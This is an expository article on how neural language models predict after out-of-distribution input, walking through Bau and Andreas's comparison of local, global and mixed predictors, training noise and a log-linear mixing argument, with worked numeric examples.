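# How language models generalise to out-of-distribution input in next-token prediction

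## What it means for a language model to meet unfamiliar input

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It learns to do this by training on a large body of text. Input is out-of-distribution if the process that produced the training text would never, or almost never, produce it, such as a noun where only a verb can stand, an invented word, or a string of symbols in an order nobody has written before. The model still returns a full set of probabilities for such input, because its arithmetic runs on any input. Whether anyone can predict those probabilities is a question about generalisation, which is how a trained system extends what it learned to cases outside its training.

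### Next-token prediction

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The next-token distribution is a list like this, covering every token that could follow a given context. To write text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again.

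The items are tokens rather than words. A separate program called the tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. It keeps most common English words whole and splits rarer words into parts, or into single letters if necessary. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a new text can therefore contain a new word, but never a token from outside the vocabulary. So unfamiliar input is usually a new arrangement of known tokens. The exception is a token that is in the vocabulary but hardly ever appears in the training text.

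Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The training loss is the average of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the training text, and lower is better.

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. Training sets the values in these vectors, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings. The network also needs a way to use earlier tokens when it makes a prediction. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state, which it recomputes from the old state and the new embedding. Information about the first token therefore lasts only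 if every later update preserves it. The transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models, keeps a separate stream of vectors for each token. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), attention moves information from one token's stream into another's, while the feedforward layers process each token separately.

In both designs, the most recent token affects the prediction directly through its own embedding, while earlier tokens affect it through the hidden state or through attention. The network can mix these two sources of information, but because they enter by separate routes, an experimenter can disturb one and leave the other mostly unchanged.

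### Why a low loss does not settle the matter

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) defines data as out-of-distribution when they have vanishing probability under the training distribution. Covariate shift, a definition common elsewhere in machine learning, adds the assumption that the inputs change but the rule linking each input to its correct output stays the same. This assumption suits photographs, since a blurred cat is still a cat, but it suits text less well. The correct probability of a next token is the probability of the prefix followed by that token, divided by the probability of the prefix. If the prefix has probability zero, this is zero divided by zero, so there is no correct distribution for a model to match.

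Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, work out the consequences of this using a toy language whose only sentences are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Its two rules are that the numbers of a's and b's are equal and that no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero. A model could add "bb" to satisfy the first rule, or do anything else, and its loss would be the same, because "abaa" never occurs in the data over which the loss is averaged.

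They then trained a transformer on this language and gave it rule-breaking prompts of eight symbols. Averaged over 20 training runs, it completed 43.7% of them with equal numbers of a's and b's, while an untrained network completed none that way. They also trained two models with an extra training signal, which encouraged equal counts on such prompts in one model and discouraged them in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but scored very differently on the rule-breaking prompts, so fitting the data well cannot explain the 43.7%. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

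Real text rarely contains prefixes with a probability of exactly zero, but the loss barely constrains what a model predicts after very rare ones either. An error after a prefix adds to the expected loss in proportion to how often the prefix occurs. If a prefix occurs once in a billion and the model's distribution after it is off by ten units of log-probability, the average loss rises by 0.00000001, which is too little to detect in training. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the input itself. They show, in a simplified setting, that for a distribution with this ability there is another that lacks it and is arbitrarily close as measured by the loss.

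These proofs show that differing models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Mészáros and colleagues trained models on several toy languages, one of which consists of strings that start with b and contain an even number of a's. They then prompted the models with strings that start with a, which break the first rule but can still be completed in a way that satisfies the second. A recurrent network kept the number of a's even in 86% of cases on average and a transformer in 44.5%, where chance is 50%, although their test losses were practically identical (0.276 and 0.277). The transformer's results also varied across its five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is only possible if some runs nearly always kept the rule and others almost never did. The transformer did badly on familiar prompts too,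 so unfamiliarity does not fully explain its result. On the more complex toy languages, it did better than the other architectures.

Models of natural language show a milder effect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their predictions converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words than on infrequent tokens and content words, so chance affects predictions more where training data are sparse.

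### What count-based models do

Older language models avoided this uncertainty because their designers wrote the behaviour down. An n-gram model predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts. For n = 2, the bigram model, the estimate is

p(w | v) = count(v w) / count(v)

In a collection of restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so p(want | i) is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. Most pairs of words never occur in the collection, so this formula gives them a probability of zero, even though many of them are good English.

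Katz (1987), in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data*, devised a remedy called backoff for IBM's speech recognisers. His model first slightly lowers its estimates for rare sequences. The probability this frees equals the share of the sample made up of sequences that occurred exactly once. The model then distributes that probability among the words that never followed the context, in proportion to how likely each is after a shorter context. If the context never occurred, the model uses the estimates from the shorter context directly. It treats the shorter context the same way, ending if necessary with the unigram distribution, which is the overall frequency of each token regardless of context.

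The opposite remedy is the skip-gram model, which ignores the most recent word and predicts from the earlier ones. It averages over the words that could have stood in the gap:

p(w | earlier words) = Σᵥ p(v | earlier words) · p(w | earlier words, v)

*How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (Bau and Andreas, 2021) uses the prefix "Let him easter", from a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins. The phrase "him easter" does not appear in an ordinary corpus, so a model that predicts from the last two words backs off to "easter" alone and predicts something like "Sunday" or "eggs". A skip-gram model drops "easter", fills the gap with verbs that usually follow "Let him", such as "go", "sit" or "have", and predicts the words that come after those verbs, such as "to", "in" and "the". Hopkins's next word is "in", so the skip-gram model does better. Backoff is known to be weak in such cases because it treats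 the absence of "him easter" as a shortage of data, when English grammar rules the phrase out. If the odd word were a correct but rare choice, the skip-gram model would lose the most useful clue by dropping it.

### Local context, global context, or neither

Neural networks have no hand-written backoff rule, but the two remedies suggest two hypotheses about how they handle unfamiliar input. The local context is the most recent token or tokens, here "easter", and the global context is the rest of the input, "Let him". A local predictor is an idealised model that uses only the local context, and a global predictor is one that uses only the global context. A network's output on unfamiliar input might resemble that of either predictor, or a blend of the two. It might also resemble neither and drift towards the unigram distribution, much as classifiers were found to drift towards a constant guess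 in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023).

Choosing between these hypotheses takes a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

d(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

It equals the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no outcome. The invented figures below show the distributions after "Let him easter" for a vocabulary of only three tokens.

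| | "Sunday" | "in" | "the" | Distance from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Local predictor | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Global predictor | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Unigram distribution | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For the global predictor the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and half their sum is 0.2. It is the closest of the three, although the network gives "Sunday" three times the probability that the global predictor does, which suggests that "easter" still affects the network's prediction. This measure's upper limit of 1 is useful when averaging over many contexts. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Fehlauer and colleagues used, has no upper limit, so a few very bad predictions can dominate the average for a hypothesis that is right nearly everywhere else.

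### Kinds of unfamiliarity

All of this assumes that the input is unfamiliar, which is hard to establish for a large model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the training mixture is usually opaque, so a model can look robust merely because a test resembles something in it. Hopkins's line, for example, would be unfamiliar to a small model trained on news reports, but a model trained on much of the web has very probably been trained on the poem.

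Researchers often get round this by training a small model themselves and controlling what makes the input unfamiliar. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 and therefore almost free of typing errors. The model read single characters, so that a misspelling would not also change how the word was split into tokens, and the experimenters put typos into a chosen share of the words. Experiments on large models have to rely on input that is unlikely to occur in any corpus. With either method, different kinds of unfamiliar input leave the model different information to use.

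| Kind of unfamiliarity | Example | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word in an impossible place | "Let him easter" | The usual continuations of the word, and the sentence before it |
| Invented word | "They glorped the" | Grammatical words, endings such as "-ed", word order |
| Unfamiliar split of familiar text | "pizza" as five separate letters | The text itself, letter for letter |
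| Under-trained token | A vocabulary entry almost absent from the training text | The surrounding tokens, but hardly anything about the token itself |
| Unfamiliar rule | Symbols in an order that follows a new pattern | Examples of the pattern earlier in the input |

The local and global predictors apply better to some rows than to others. After an under-trained token, the local predictor has almost no occurrences to count. After the letters of "pizza" it has many, but the final "a", as a separate token, is normally the English article, so its usual continuations are unrelated to food. With a new pattern, the frequencies in the training text may not help at all, and any correct prediction must come from the input. Only a familiar word in an impossible place leaves both predictors well defined and clearly in conflict, which makes it the cleanest test of the three hypotheses.

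## A common word in an impossible place

Bau and Andreas give two more odd sentence openings from published text besides "Let him easter". "The pandemic won't end children can", a typo from the homepage of the *New York Times*, lacks a word, presumably "until". "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate", from a travel magazine, is grammatical, but a pizza cannot eat. In each case a model has to predict the next word even though the preceding words hardly fit together.

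### When a context counts as surprising

To turn such examples into an experiment, Bau and Andreas split the input into its last token, L, and everything before it, G. They set two thresholds, ε and τ, and call the context surprising if the language model's own probabilities meet three conditions:

p(L | G) < ε

p(L) > τ

p(gᵢ | g₁, …, gᵢ₋₁) > τ, for every token gᵢ in G

The first condition makes the last token unlikely in its position. The second requires the token to be common, so that the model has had many chances to learn what usually follows it. The third requires G to be ordinary text, in which every token is reasonably likely given the ones before it. The pizza sentence fits the definition well, because "ate" is a familiar verb, "After we ate the pizza, the pizza" is an ordinary opening, and only the combination is odd. The other two examples fit less well. "Easter" is not an especially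 common word, and the pandemic sentence already becomes unlikely at "children", one word before the end.

In the natural-language experiments, Bau and Andreas cut held-out sentences short at random points to get G. They chose L at random from the language's 198 most common tokens, considering only those to which their best model gave a probability below 1/198 in that position. So ε is 1/198, or about 0.005. For τ they used the smallest probability that the model gave to any token in ordinary text, so a real sentence automatically meets the third condition.

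The most common tokens in English news are mostly punctuation and words such as "the", "of" and "said", so a typical test context would have looked more like "Officials said the of" than like the pizza sentence. The threshold is also easy to fall below. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 198 of the 16,384 tokens in the English vocabulary can reach 1/198 at any position, and usually far fewer do. The word "also" could easily fall below it after "The minister", even in a good sentence. Some of the test contexts were therefore probably unusual rather than impossible, and the network could predict in them much as it does in any other text.

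### Local, global and mixed predictions

For a next token w, the local predictor is the bigram probability p_L(w) = p(w | L). The global predictor, p_G(w), is the skip-gram average with all of G as the earlier words. After "the pizza ate", the local predictor would favour words that follow "ate" anywhere, such as "the", "a" or "lunch". The global predictor disregards which word follows "pizza" but still allows for a word there, such as "was", "tasted" or "had", so it would favour "cold", "good" or "been" next. In an appendix, Bau and Andreas also plot an "ignore" hypothesis, under which the network behaves as if the odd word were absent and predicts "was" or "tasted" next.

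Bau and Andreas use the names "lexical" and "syntactic" instead of "local" and "global" in the abstract of the version published at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. "Global" is more accurate than "syntactic", because removing one word from a sentence leaves its topic as well as its grammar.

Both sources can be informative even when they conflict, so a network might combine them. Bau and Andreas test two formulas for doing this, which Heafield, Geigle and colleagues, in *Normalized Log-Linear Interpolation of Backoff Language Models is Efficient*, trace to work on count-based models from 1980 and 1998. In both formulas, the interpolation weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the global predictor:

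Linear: p(w) = α · p_G(w) + (1 − α) · p_L(w)

Log-linear: p(w) = p_G(w)^α · p_L(w)^(1 − α) / Z

Z is the sum of p_G(w)^α · p_L(w)^(1 − α) over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The name "log-linear" comes from taking logarithms, which turns the product into a weighted sum:

log p(w) = α · log p_G(w) + (1 − α) · log p_L(w) − log Z

The table shows an invented case with three possible next tokens and equal weights (α = 0.5).

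| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local predictor | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Global predictor | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Linear mixture | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Log-linear mixture | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The linear mixture is the plain average. For the log-linear mixture, we multiply the square roots of the two probabilities, which gives √(0.70 · 0.05) ≈ 0.187 for A, √(0.25 · 0.25) = 0.25 for B and 0.187 for C. Dividing these by their sum, 0.624, gives 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30.

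The linear mixture gives A and C the highest probabilities because strong support from either predictor is enough. The log-linear mixture gives B the highest probability, although neither predictor ranks it first, because a token needs support from both. If one predictor gives a token zero probability, the log-linear mixture does too, while an equal linear mixture gives it half the other predictor's probability.

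Bau and Andreas's log-linear formula is slightly more general than the one above. It gives each predictor its own exponent between 0 and 1, and the exponents need not sum to one. With both exponents at 1, the probabilities in the example are 0.26, 0.47 and 0.26, so larger exponents make the mixture more confident.

A result from Heafield and colleagues gave some reason to expect log-linear mixing to do well. They combined n-gram models built from 21 collections of text on other subjects to predict the words of TED talks. Log-linear mixing reached a perplexity of 72.58, against 75.91 for linear mixing. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. But they were looking for a good way to build a predictor, whereas Bau and Andreas wanted to know which formula describes a network that wasn't designed to do any mixing.

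### An impossible symbol in an artificial language

The strictest version of the experiment uses artificial languages generated by finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states, joined by arrows labelled with symbols. To produce a sentence, it starts in one state, follows arrows at random and writes down the symbol on each. Bau and Andreas generated three automata at random, each with 8 states and 128 symbols, and trained networks on 128,000 examples. To make a surprising context, they had an automaton produce part of a sentence, then added to the end a symbol that is not on any arrow leaving its current state. The automaton has zero probability of producing the resulting string, so the string has no correct continuation.

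They could calculate both predictors exactly from the automaton and make them equally informative. Each state has arrows to about four others, and each symbol appears on about four arrows, so knowing either the state before the odd symbol or the symbol itself narrows the next state to about four candidates.

Suppose the automaton is in state 3, from which it can go to states 1, 2, 5 and 7. The appended symbol is k, which appears on arrows into states 2, 4, 6 and 8 but on none of the arrows out of state 3. The global predictor assigns probability to symbols that can follow state 1, 2, 5 or 7, and the local predictor to symbols that can follow state 2, 4, 6 or 8. A log-linear mixture of the two favours symbols that both allow, such as those on the arrows out of state 2. Bau and Andreas argue that the language gives no reason to prefer either clue, so any preference must come from the network.

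### English, Finnish and Mandarin

Of the three natural languages, Finnish carries the most information in word endings and has the freest word order, Mandarin is at the opposite extreme, and English lies between them. The English data were 20,000 sentences from 2007 news articles. For Finnish and Mandarin, Bau and Andreas used treebanks, which are collections of sentences with grammatical annotations. They trained two-layer transformers and two-layer GRUs on each language. A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its hidden state each new token overwrites.

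Nobody knows the true probabilities of a natural language, so here both predictors are estimates. For the local predictor, Bau and Andreas used bigram counts from the training text. Counting fails for the global predictor, because most sentence openings occur only once. They therefore trained another network on the same data from a different random starting point. This helper network supplied the 15 most likely tokens after G, v₁ to v₁₅, and then the distribution that would follow each of them:

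p_G(w) ≈ Σᵢ p′(vᵢ | G) · p′(w | G, vᵢ), for i = 1 to 15

Here p′ stands for the helper's probabilities. The helper never receives the odd token, so it only has to predict after likely continuations of ordinary text, which training prepared it to do.

Using the original network for this job would have been simpler but would have weakened the test. Any peculiarity in that network's weights could have affected both the prediction and the behaviour being predicted, and the two might have matched for that reason alone. With a separate helper, a match has to come from what the two networks share, such as training data and architecture.

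The helper does not remove every advantage of this kind. Networks of the same design may share tendencies, such as spreading a little probability over thousands of tokens, and the global predictor would have them too. The local predictor is built from raw counts, so it gives zero probability to every pair of tokens absent from the training text. This disadvantage makes its good results in English more convincing and its poor results in Finnish and Mandarin weaker evidence against it.

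The 15-token limit may matter as well. If the 15 candidates hold only 60% of the probability after G, the estimated global predictor adds up to 0.6. A network whose prediction was exactly proportional to it would still be at a distance of 0.2. Bau and Andreas's formula has no step to correct this, although their code may have had one. Log-linear mixing restores the total to one by dividing by Z, but linear mixing does not. Part of any advantage of the log-linear formula could come from this difference.

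### A baseline and a ceiling

Bau and Andreas define the accuracy of a hypothesis as one minus its average total variation distance from the network over all the surprising contexts. An accuracy of 1 would mean the hypothesis reproduces the network's distribution exactly in every one of these contexts. They got similar results with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another bounded measure.

A number on this scale means little without a baseline. The baseline here was the unigram distribution, which gives the same prediction in every context. A hypothesis that does no better captures nothing about how the network uses its input.

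For the upper reference point, Bau and Andreas trained more networks from scratch on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and measured how well one network's predictions matched another's. Random differences between training runs affect what a network does in surprising contexts, and no hypothesis based on the data alone can predict those effects. So if a formula matches one network's predictions as closely as a second network does, it explains about as much as the data can.

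Bau and Andreas call this a rough upper bound. It is only rough because a good description of the average network can beat it. For example, if one network gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the networks are 0.2 apart, but a formula that predicts 0.5 for each token is only 0.1 from either network.

Later work gives some support to the idea behind it. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) compared the predictions of five training runs on about 6,000 seven-token contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When the runs agreed, an n-gram rule usually described their predictions well, even if the context was rare in the training data. No single rule could fit predictions that differed between runs, and Nguyen suggests treating those predictions as noise.

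### Which hypothesis fits best

In every language, at least one of the two pure predictors fits the networks well. The local predictor fits better for the automata and English, while the global predictor fits better for Finnish and Mandarin, where the local one does poorly. A mixture often fits substantially better than either, and the log-linear mixture fits slightly better than the linear one. In several cases the mixtures come close to the ceiling. GRUs are generally more predictable than transformers.

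The result for the automata is the most informative about the networks themselves, because the automata's strings are truly impossible, both predictors are exact, and the language gives no reason to prefer the last symbol. Yet the networks' predictions follow the last symbol more closely than they follow the earlier sequence. Backoff would do the same, although nobody built it into these networks. The evidence comes from 100 contexts and three automata built to the same recipe, so the result may not hold for languages with a different structure.

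For natural language, Bau and Andreas chose the mixture weights that gave the lowest error on the evaluation contexts themselves. Since α = 0 is the local predictor and α = 1 the global one, the fitted mixture can't do worse on those contexts than the better of the two, so only the size of its lead is informative. Fitting one or two numbers to 200 contexts is unlikely to produce a large spurious gain, so a substantial lead is probably real.

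The small advantage of log-linear over linear mixing is much less certain. The log-linear formula has an extra adjustable exponent, and the samples are small. If accuracy varied between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 200 contexts would have a standard error of about 0.02. The comparison between the formulas is more precise than that because both were tested on the same contexts. Still, Bau and Andreas's error bars cover variation between training runs but not the choice of contexts.

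For English, the best log-linear weight is about 0.5, even though the local predictor alone beats the global one. For Finnish and Mandarin, the best mixture is closer to the global end. At equal weights, a confident predictor influences a log-linear mixture more than a vague one does, so a weight of 0.5 does not imply equal influence. For example, mixing (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) log-linearly at equal weights gives about (0.82, 0.10, 0.08), which is a distance of 0.16 from the confident distribution and 0.52 from the vague one. The equal linear mixture is 0.34 from each.

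Bau and Andreas did not find out why the results differ between languages. Word order and word endings cannot explain the difference on their own, because Finnish relies most on endings and Mandarin most on word order, yet their results are similar, while English lies between them and gives a different result. Tokenisation also differed, since English and Finnish words could be split into smaller tokens, whereas the Mandarin data kept whole words and replaced rare ones with an "unknown" token. The texts came from different sources, and the bigram counts may have been less reliable for some languages than for others. An experiment on matched text, such as translations of the same articles, with one method of tokenisation would show whether the difference comes from the languages themselves.

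### Mixing or switching

An average over many contexts could hide a network that follows the local predictor in some contexts and the global predictor in others, without ever blending them. The success of linear mixing is evidence against this. Let d be the distance between the local and global predictions in some context. A linear mixture with weight α on the global prediction is then αd from the local prediction and (1 − α)d from the global one. If the network always followed one or the other, the mixture's average error would therefore be a linear function of α, with a minimum at α = 0 or α = 1, so one of the pure predictors would do at least as well as any linear mixture.

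In the three-token example, the two predictors are 0.65 apart. If a network switched between them half the time, each pure predictor would have an average error of 0.325, and so would every linear mixture. Switching alone cannot explain a mixture that beats both pure predictors by a clear margin. At least some of the networks' individual predictions must therefore have differed from both.

The network's predictions may not have been true blends, though. Averaging two distributions tends to spread probability over more tokens, so a network that was just less certain in strange contexts might produce predictions that resemble the average without combining any evidence. The unigram baseline is a partial check on this, since it uses no evidence from the context. A sharper test would be to take only the tokens on which the two predictors disagree strongly and check whether the network's probability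 for each lies between theirs.

Bau and Andreas suggest that networks process local and global context independently, then combine the results. Output distributions can show only that a network behaves as if it did this, not that it does so internally. Bau and Andreas also give a mathematical argument for why such behaviour might arise, and report that noise during training can shift the balance between local and global context.

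A single fixed weight is probably too simple. An out-of-place "of" almost guarantees that a noun phrase follows, while an out-of-place comma leaves many possibilities open, so a network could reasonably vary the weight from word to word. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes a mechanism of this sort for patterns that a transformer picks up from its input. The prediction is a linear mixture of statistics for longer and shorter patterns, with weights that depend on how often each pattern has occurred in the sequence so far. A long pattern gets most of the weight when it has many matches, and the weight shifts to shorter patterns when it has few. Bau and Andreas could not detect this kind of variation because they fitted one setting per language and architecture. If the weights do vary, the accuracies they report understate how well mixing describes the networks.

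### What is known about larger models

There appears to be no published replication of this experiment on a large model, although one may exist under a different description. A replication would matter because the 2021 natural-language models were small and trained on little text. At about 25 tokens per English news sentence, 20,000 sentences come to roughly half a million tokens, while the GRU's embedding table alone contains 16.8 million numbers (16,384 tokens times 1,024 values each). With so little text, a network sees the most common words thousands of times but has few chances to learn how a whole sentence constrains its next word. That shortage could partly explain the preference for local context in English.

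In the closest later work, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied how models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters predict ordinary text. They predicted the log-probability that a model gives to a word from a weighted sum of the log of its unigram probability, the log of its probability after the four preceding words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The two log-probability terms have the same form as log-linear mixing, without the division by Z. Except in the earliest steps of training, the weighted sum accounted for at least half of the variation in log-probability in every model they tested. Unlike Bau and Andreas, they checked the fit on separate data, and it hardly changed.

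This makes it plausible that simple combinations of statistics describe large models too, at least roughly, but it does not show that large models treat an impossible word as the small ones did. Michaelov and colleagues scored only the word that actually came next in each sentence, and none of their three measures skips the last word, as the global predictor does. They also found that larger models' predictions move further from short n-grams during training than smaller models' predictions do. A local predictor based on one word might therefore describe a large model less well than it described the networks of 2021.

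The definition of "local" may need to cover more words in deeper models. Bau and Andreas point out that theirs could cover several words, but they tested only one. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), which Andreas co-wrote, gives a reason to try more. It uses total variation distance to compare transformers with n-gram models built from counts in the input. A two-layer transformer was closer to a model that uses one preceding token than to one that uses two. A twelve-layer transformer was close to the model that uses two preceding tokens, at a distance of 0.21, and closer still, at 0.16, to a model that learned how to weight the different n-gram statistics. The natural-language transformers that Bau and Andreas tested in 2021 had two layers. In a deeper network, the clearest conflict might be between the last few words and the rest of the context, and a one-word local predictor could miss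 it.

Nguyen's study supports keeping a global predictor in the comparison. It used rules that can keep a token, drop it, or average over everything that could stand in its place, and averaging is how the global predictor treats the last word. With up to seven tokens of context, rules based only on the most recent unbroken run of tokens matched a transformer's top prediction 65.6% of the time on new stories. Allowing rules that drop or average over tokens raised this to 78.0%. Some of the increase comes from having more rules to choose from, because Nguyen chose, for each prediction, the rule that best matched the transformer's output.

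Much of what a replication would need is already available. The Pythia models, which Michaelov and colleagues used, have public training data, so researchers can count bigrams in the text the models learned from. Each model of up to 410 million parameters also has ten versions with different random seeds. One version could supply the global predictor and the others the ceiling. Bau and Andreas's account worked less well for transformers, and this replication would extend the test to much larger ones with much more training.

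## Why the two sources combine, and how training noise shifts the balance

In the 2021 networks, the balance between local and global context was a by-product of training and varied by language. Bau and Andreas tested whether they could shift it by adding noise during training. They also gave a mathematical argument for why a model might combine the two sources.

### Two kinds of noise

Both kinds of noise apply only during training. With token replacement, each input token has a fixed chance of being replaced by one drawn from the unigram distribution. State dropout sets a random share of the numbers that carry earlier context to zero. These numbers are the hidden state in a GRU and the attention outputs in a transformer. The helper network behind the global predictor was always trained without noise.

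Token replacement should favour the global predictor, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose that noise replaces the last token with probability r. Nothing in the input marks a false token, but the context gives a clue:

P(L is noise | G, L) = r · p(L) / (r · p(L) + (1 − r) · p(L | G))

Suppose r = 0.1 and L is a token that makes up 1% of all text. If L fits the context well, with p(L | G) = 0.2, the probability that it is noise is about 0.006. If p(L | G) is 0.0001, the probability is 0.92. When L is noise, the best prediction averages over the tokens that could belong in its place, as the global predictor does. Token replacement therefore makes surprising contexts common in training, and the correct prediction in them is mostly the global one. It is not entirely global because the false token may be in G instead, in which case L is genuine.

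By the same formula, the effect should be weaker in the natural-language tests, where p(L | G) only had to be below 1/198. At p(L | G) = 0.004, the probability of noise is 0.22.

State dropout damages the information that the hidden state carries from earlier tokens but doesn't affect the last token's embedding. In a GRU, the damage can build up over successive steps. If each step zeroes a new random 20% of the hidden state, a given entry has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of never being zeroed in ten steps. A network can compensate by storing the same information in several entries, but the last token is still the more reliable source.

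### What the noise changed

The effects were small but mostly in the expected direction. Token replacement raised the global predictor's accuracy and sometimes lowered the local one's. State dropout raised the local predictor's accuracy in every case and often lowered the global one's. Bau and Andreas plot these results for GRUs on all the languages, but for transformers only on the automata.

In the natural languages, however, token replacement improved the unigram baseline as much as it improved the global predictor, so the networks may have been using less context of any kind. This could look like a shift towards global context, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network gives three tokens probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the global predictor gives them (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and their unigram probabilities are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If noise makes the network blend in 20% of the unigram distribution,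 its prediction becomes (0.60, 0.22, 0.18). Its distance from the unigram distribution falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and its distance from the global predictor falls from 0.4 to 0.3, even though it makes no more use of the global context.

There is independent evidence that token replacement has this effect. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, worked out what it does to a bigram model:

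p_noisy(w | v) = (1 − r) · p(w | v) + r · p(w)

A bigram model has no other context to check v against, so it discounts every v by the same amount and shifts that weight to the unigram distribution. A network with more context could do better, but Xie and colleagues found that when recurrent networks were trained on news text with noise, their predictions on ordinary sentences also moved closer to the unigram distribution.

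In the automata, token replacement improved the global predictor without improving the baseline, so the networks probably did rely more on the earlier symbols. Accordingly, Bau and Andreas claim an effect of noise only "in some languages" in the published abstract. The dropout result needs less caution because dropout often made the unigram baseline worse, whereas a network that was merely using less context would have moved towards it. One could settle the question about token replacement in natural language by adding the unigram distribution to the mixture as a third component and checking whether the global predictor's weight still rises with noise.

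We can infer little from the dropout result about today's largest models, because their developers have mostly stopped using dropout. According to Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, these models go through their training text about once and hardly overfit, so they have little need for dropout. In their experiments, models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters predicted text better when trained without dropout.

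Token replacement could become more common as developers run short of new text and train repeatedly on the same data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter transformer for many passes over 75 million tokens. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the best loss on held-out text from 4.015 to 3.841, while replacing them with a special mask token lowered it only to 3.910. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mask shows the model where information is missing, whereas the model has to infer from the context that a random token is wrong. This is the same inference as in the formula above, but they did not test whether training with random tokens makes the model favour global context after a surprising token.

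### Predicting as if the odd word had not arrived

After "the pizza ate", the global predictor favours words such as "cold", while the "ignore" hypothesis favours "was", because it drops both "ate" and its place in the sentence.

The better prediction depends on how the mistake came about. The global predictor is right if the writer typed "ate" instead of "was", while the ignore hypothesis is right if "ate" is an extra word. In "The pandemic won't end children can", the writer left out a word but intended the last one, so the local predictor is a better guide than it would be after an extra word.

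Ordinary text contains all these mistakes, but token replacement produces wrong words and not extra ones, so it does not encourage a network to behave as the ignore hypothesis predicts. Training with randomly inserted tokens might do so. Bau and Andreas draw no conclusion about the ignore hypothesis from their plots.

### Why adding scores multiplies probabilities

Bau and Andreas's explanation for the mixing, which they call Proposition 1, concerns a log-linear model. Such a model gives every possible next token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The scores come from indicator features, each of which is 1 if the context has a certain property and 0 otherwise. Here there is one feature for each global context G, one for each last token L, and one for each conjunction, or pair, of the two. The score of a token w is therefore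 a sum of three weights:

s(w) = a(w, G) + b(w, L) + c(w, G, L)

Training chooses the weights that minimise

−Σ log p(next token | G, L) + λ · (sum of all squared weights)

The second term is an L2 penalty of strength λ, which pulls every weight towards zero unless the data pull the other way.

The pair weights c allow the model to learn exceptions, since it can adjust its prediction for any pair in the training data separately. But if a pair never occurs in training, no data pull on its weights, so the penalty leaves them at exactly zero. In a surprising context, only the other two weights remain:

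p(w | G, L) = exp(a(w, G)) · exp(b(w, L)) / Z

The scores add, so the probabilities multiply, which is a reason to expect log-linear rather than linear mixing. The argument so far involves no approximation.

Replacing the two factors with the global and local predictors is an approximation. The weights a and b come from a model trained on both sources together, but the proposition compares that model with a global model trained on G alone and a local model trained on L alone. Lemma 1 limits how much the weights can differ. It assumes that, on average over the training data, the full model's predictions differ by less than ε from those of each single-source model, so each source alone must predict almost as well as both together.

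At the end of training, the gradients from the data and the penalty cancel for each weight. So λ times the weight equals the gap between how often w followed the feature and how often the model predicted that it would. Two models that share a feature have the same observed frequencies, so their weights for it can differ only because their predictions differ. Those predictions differ by at most ε, so the weights differ by at most ε/λ.

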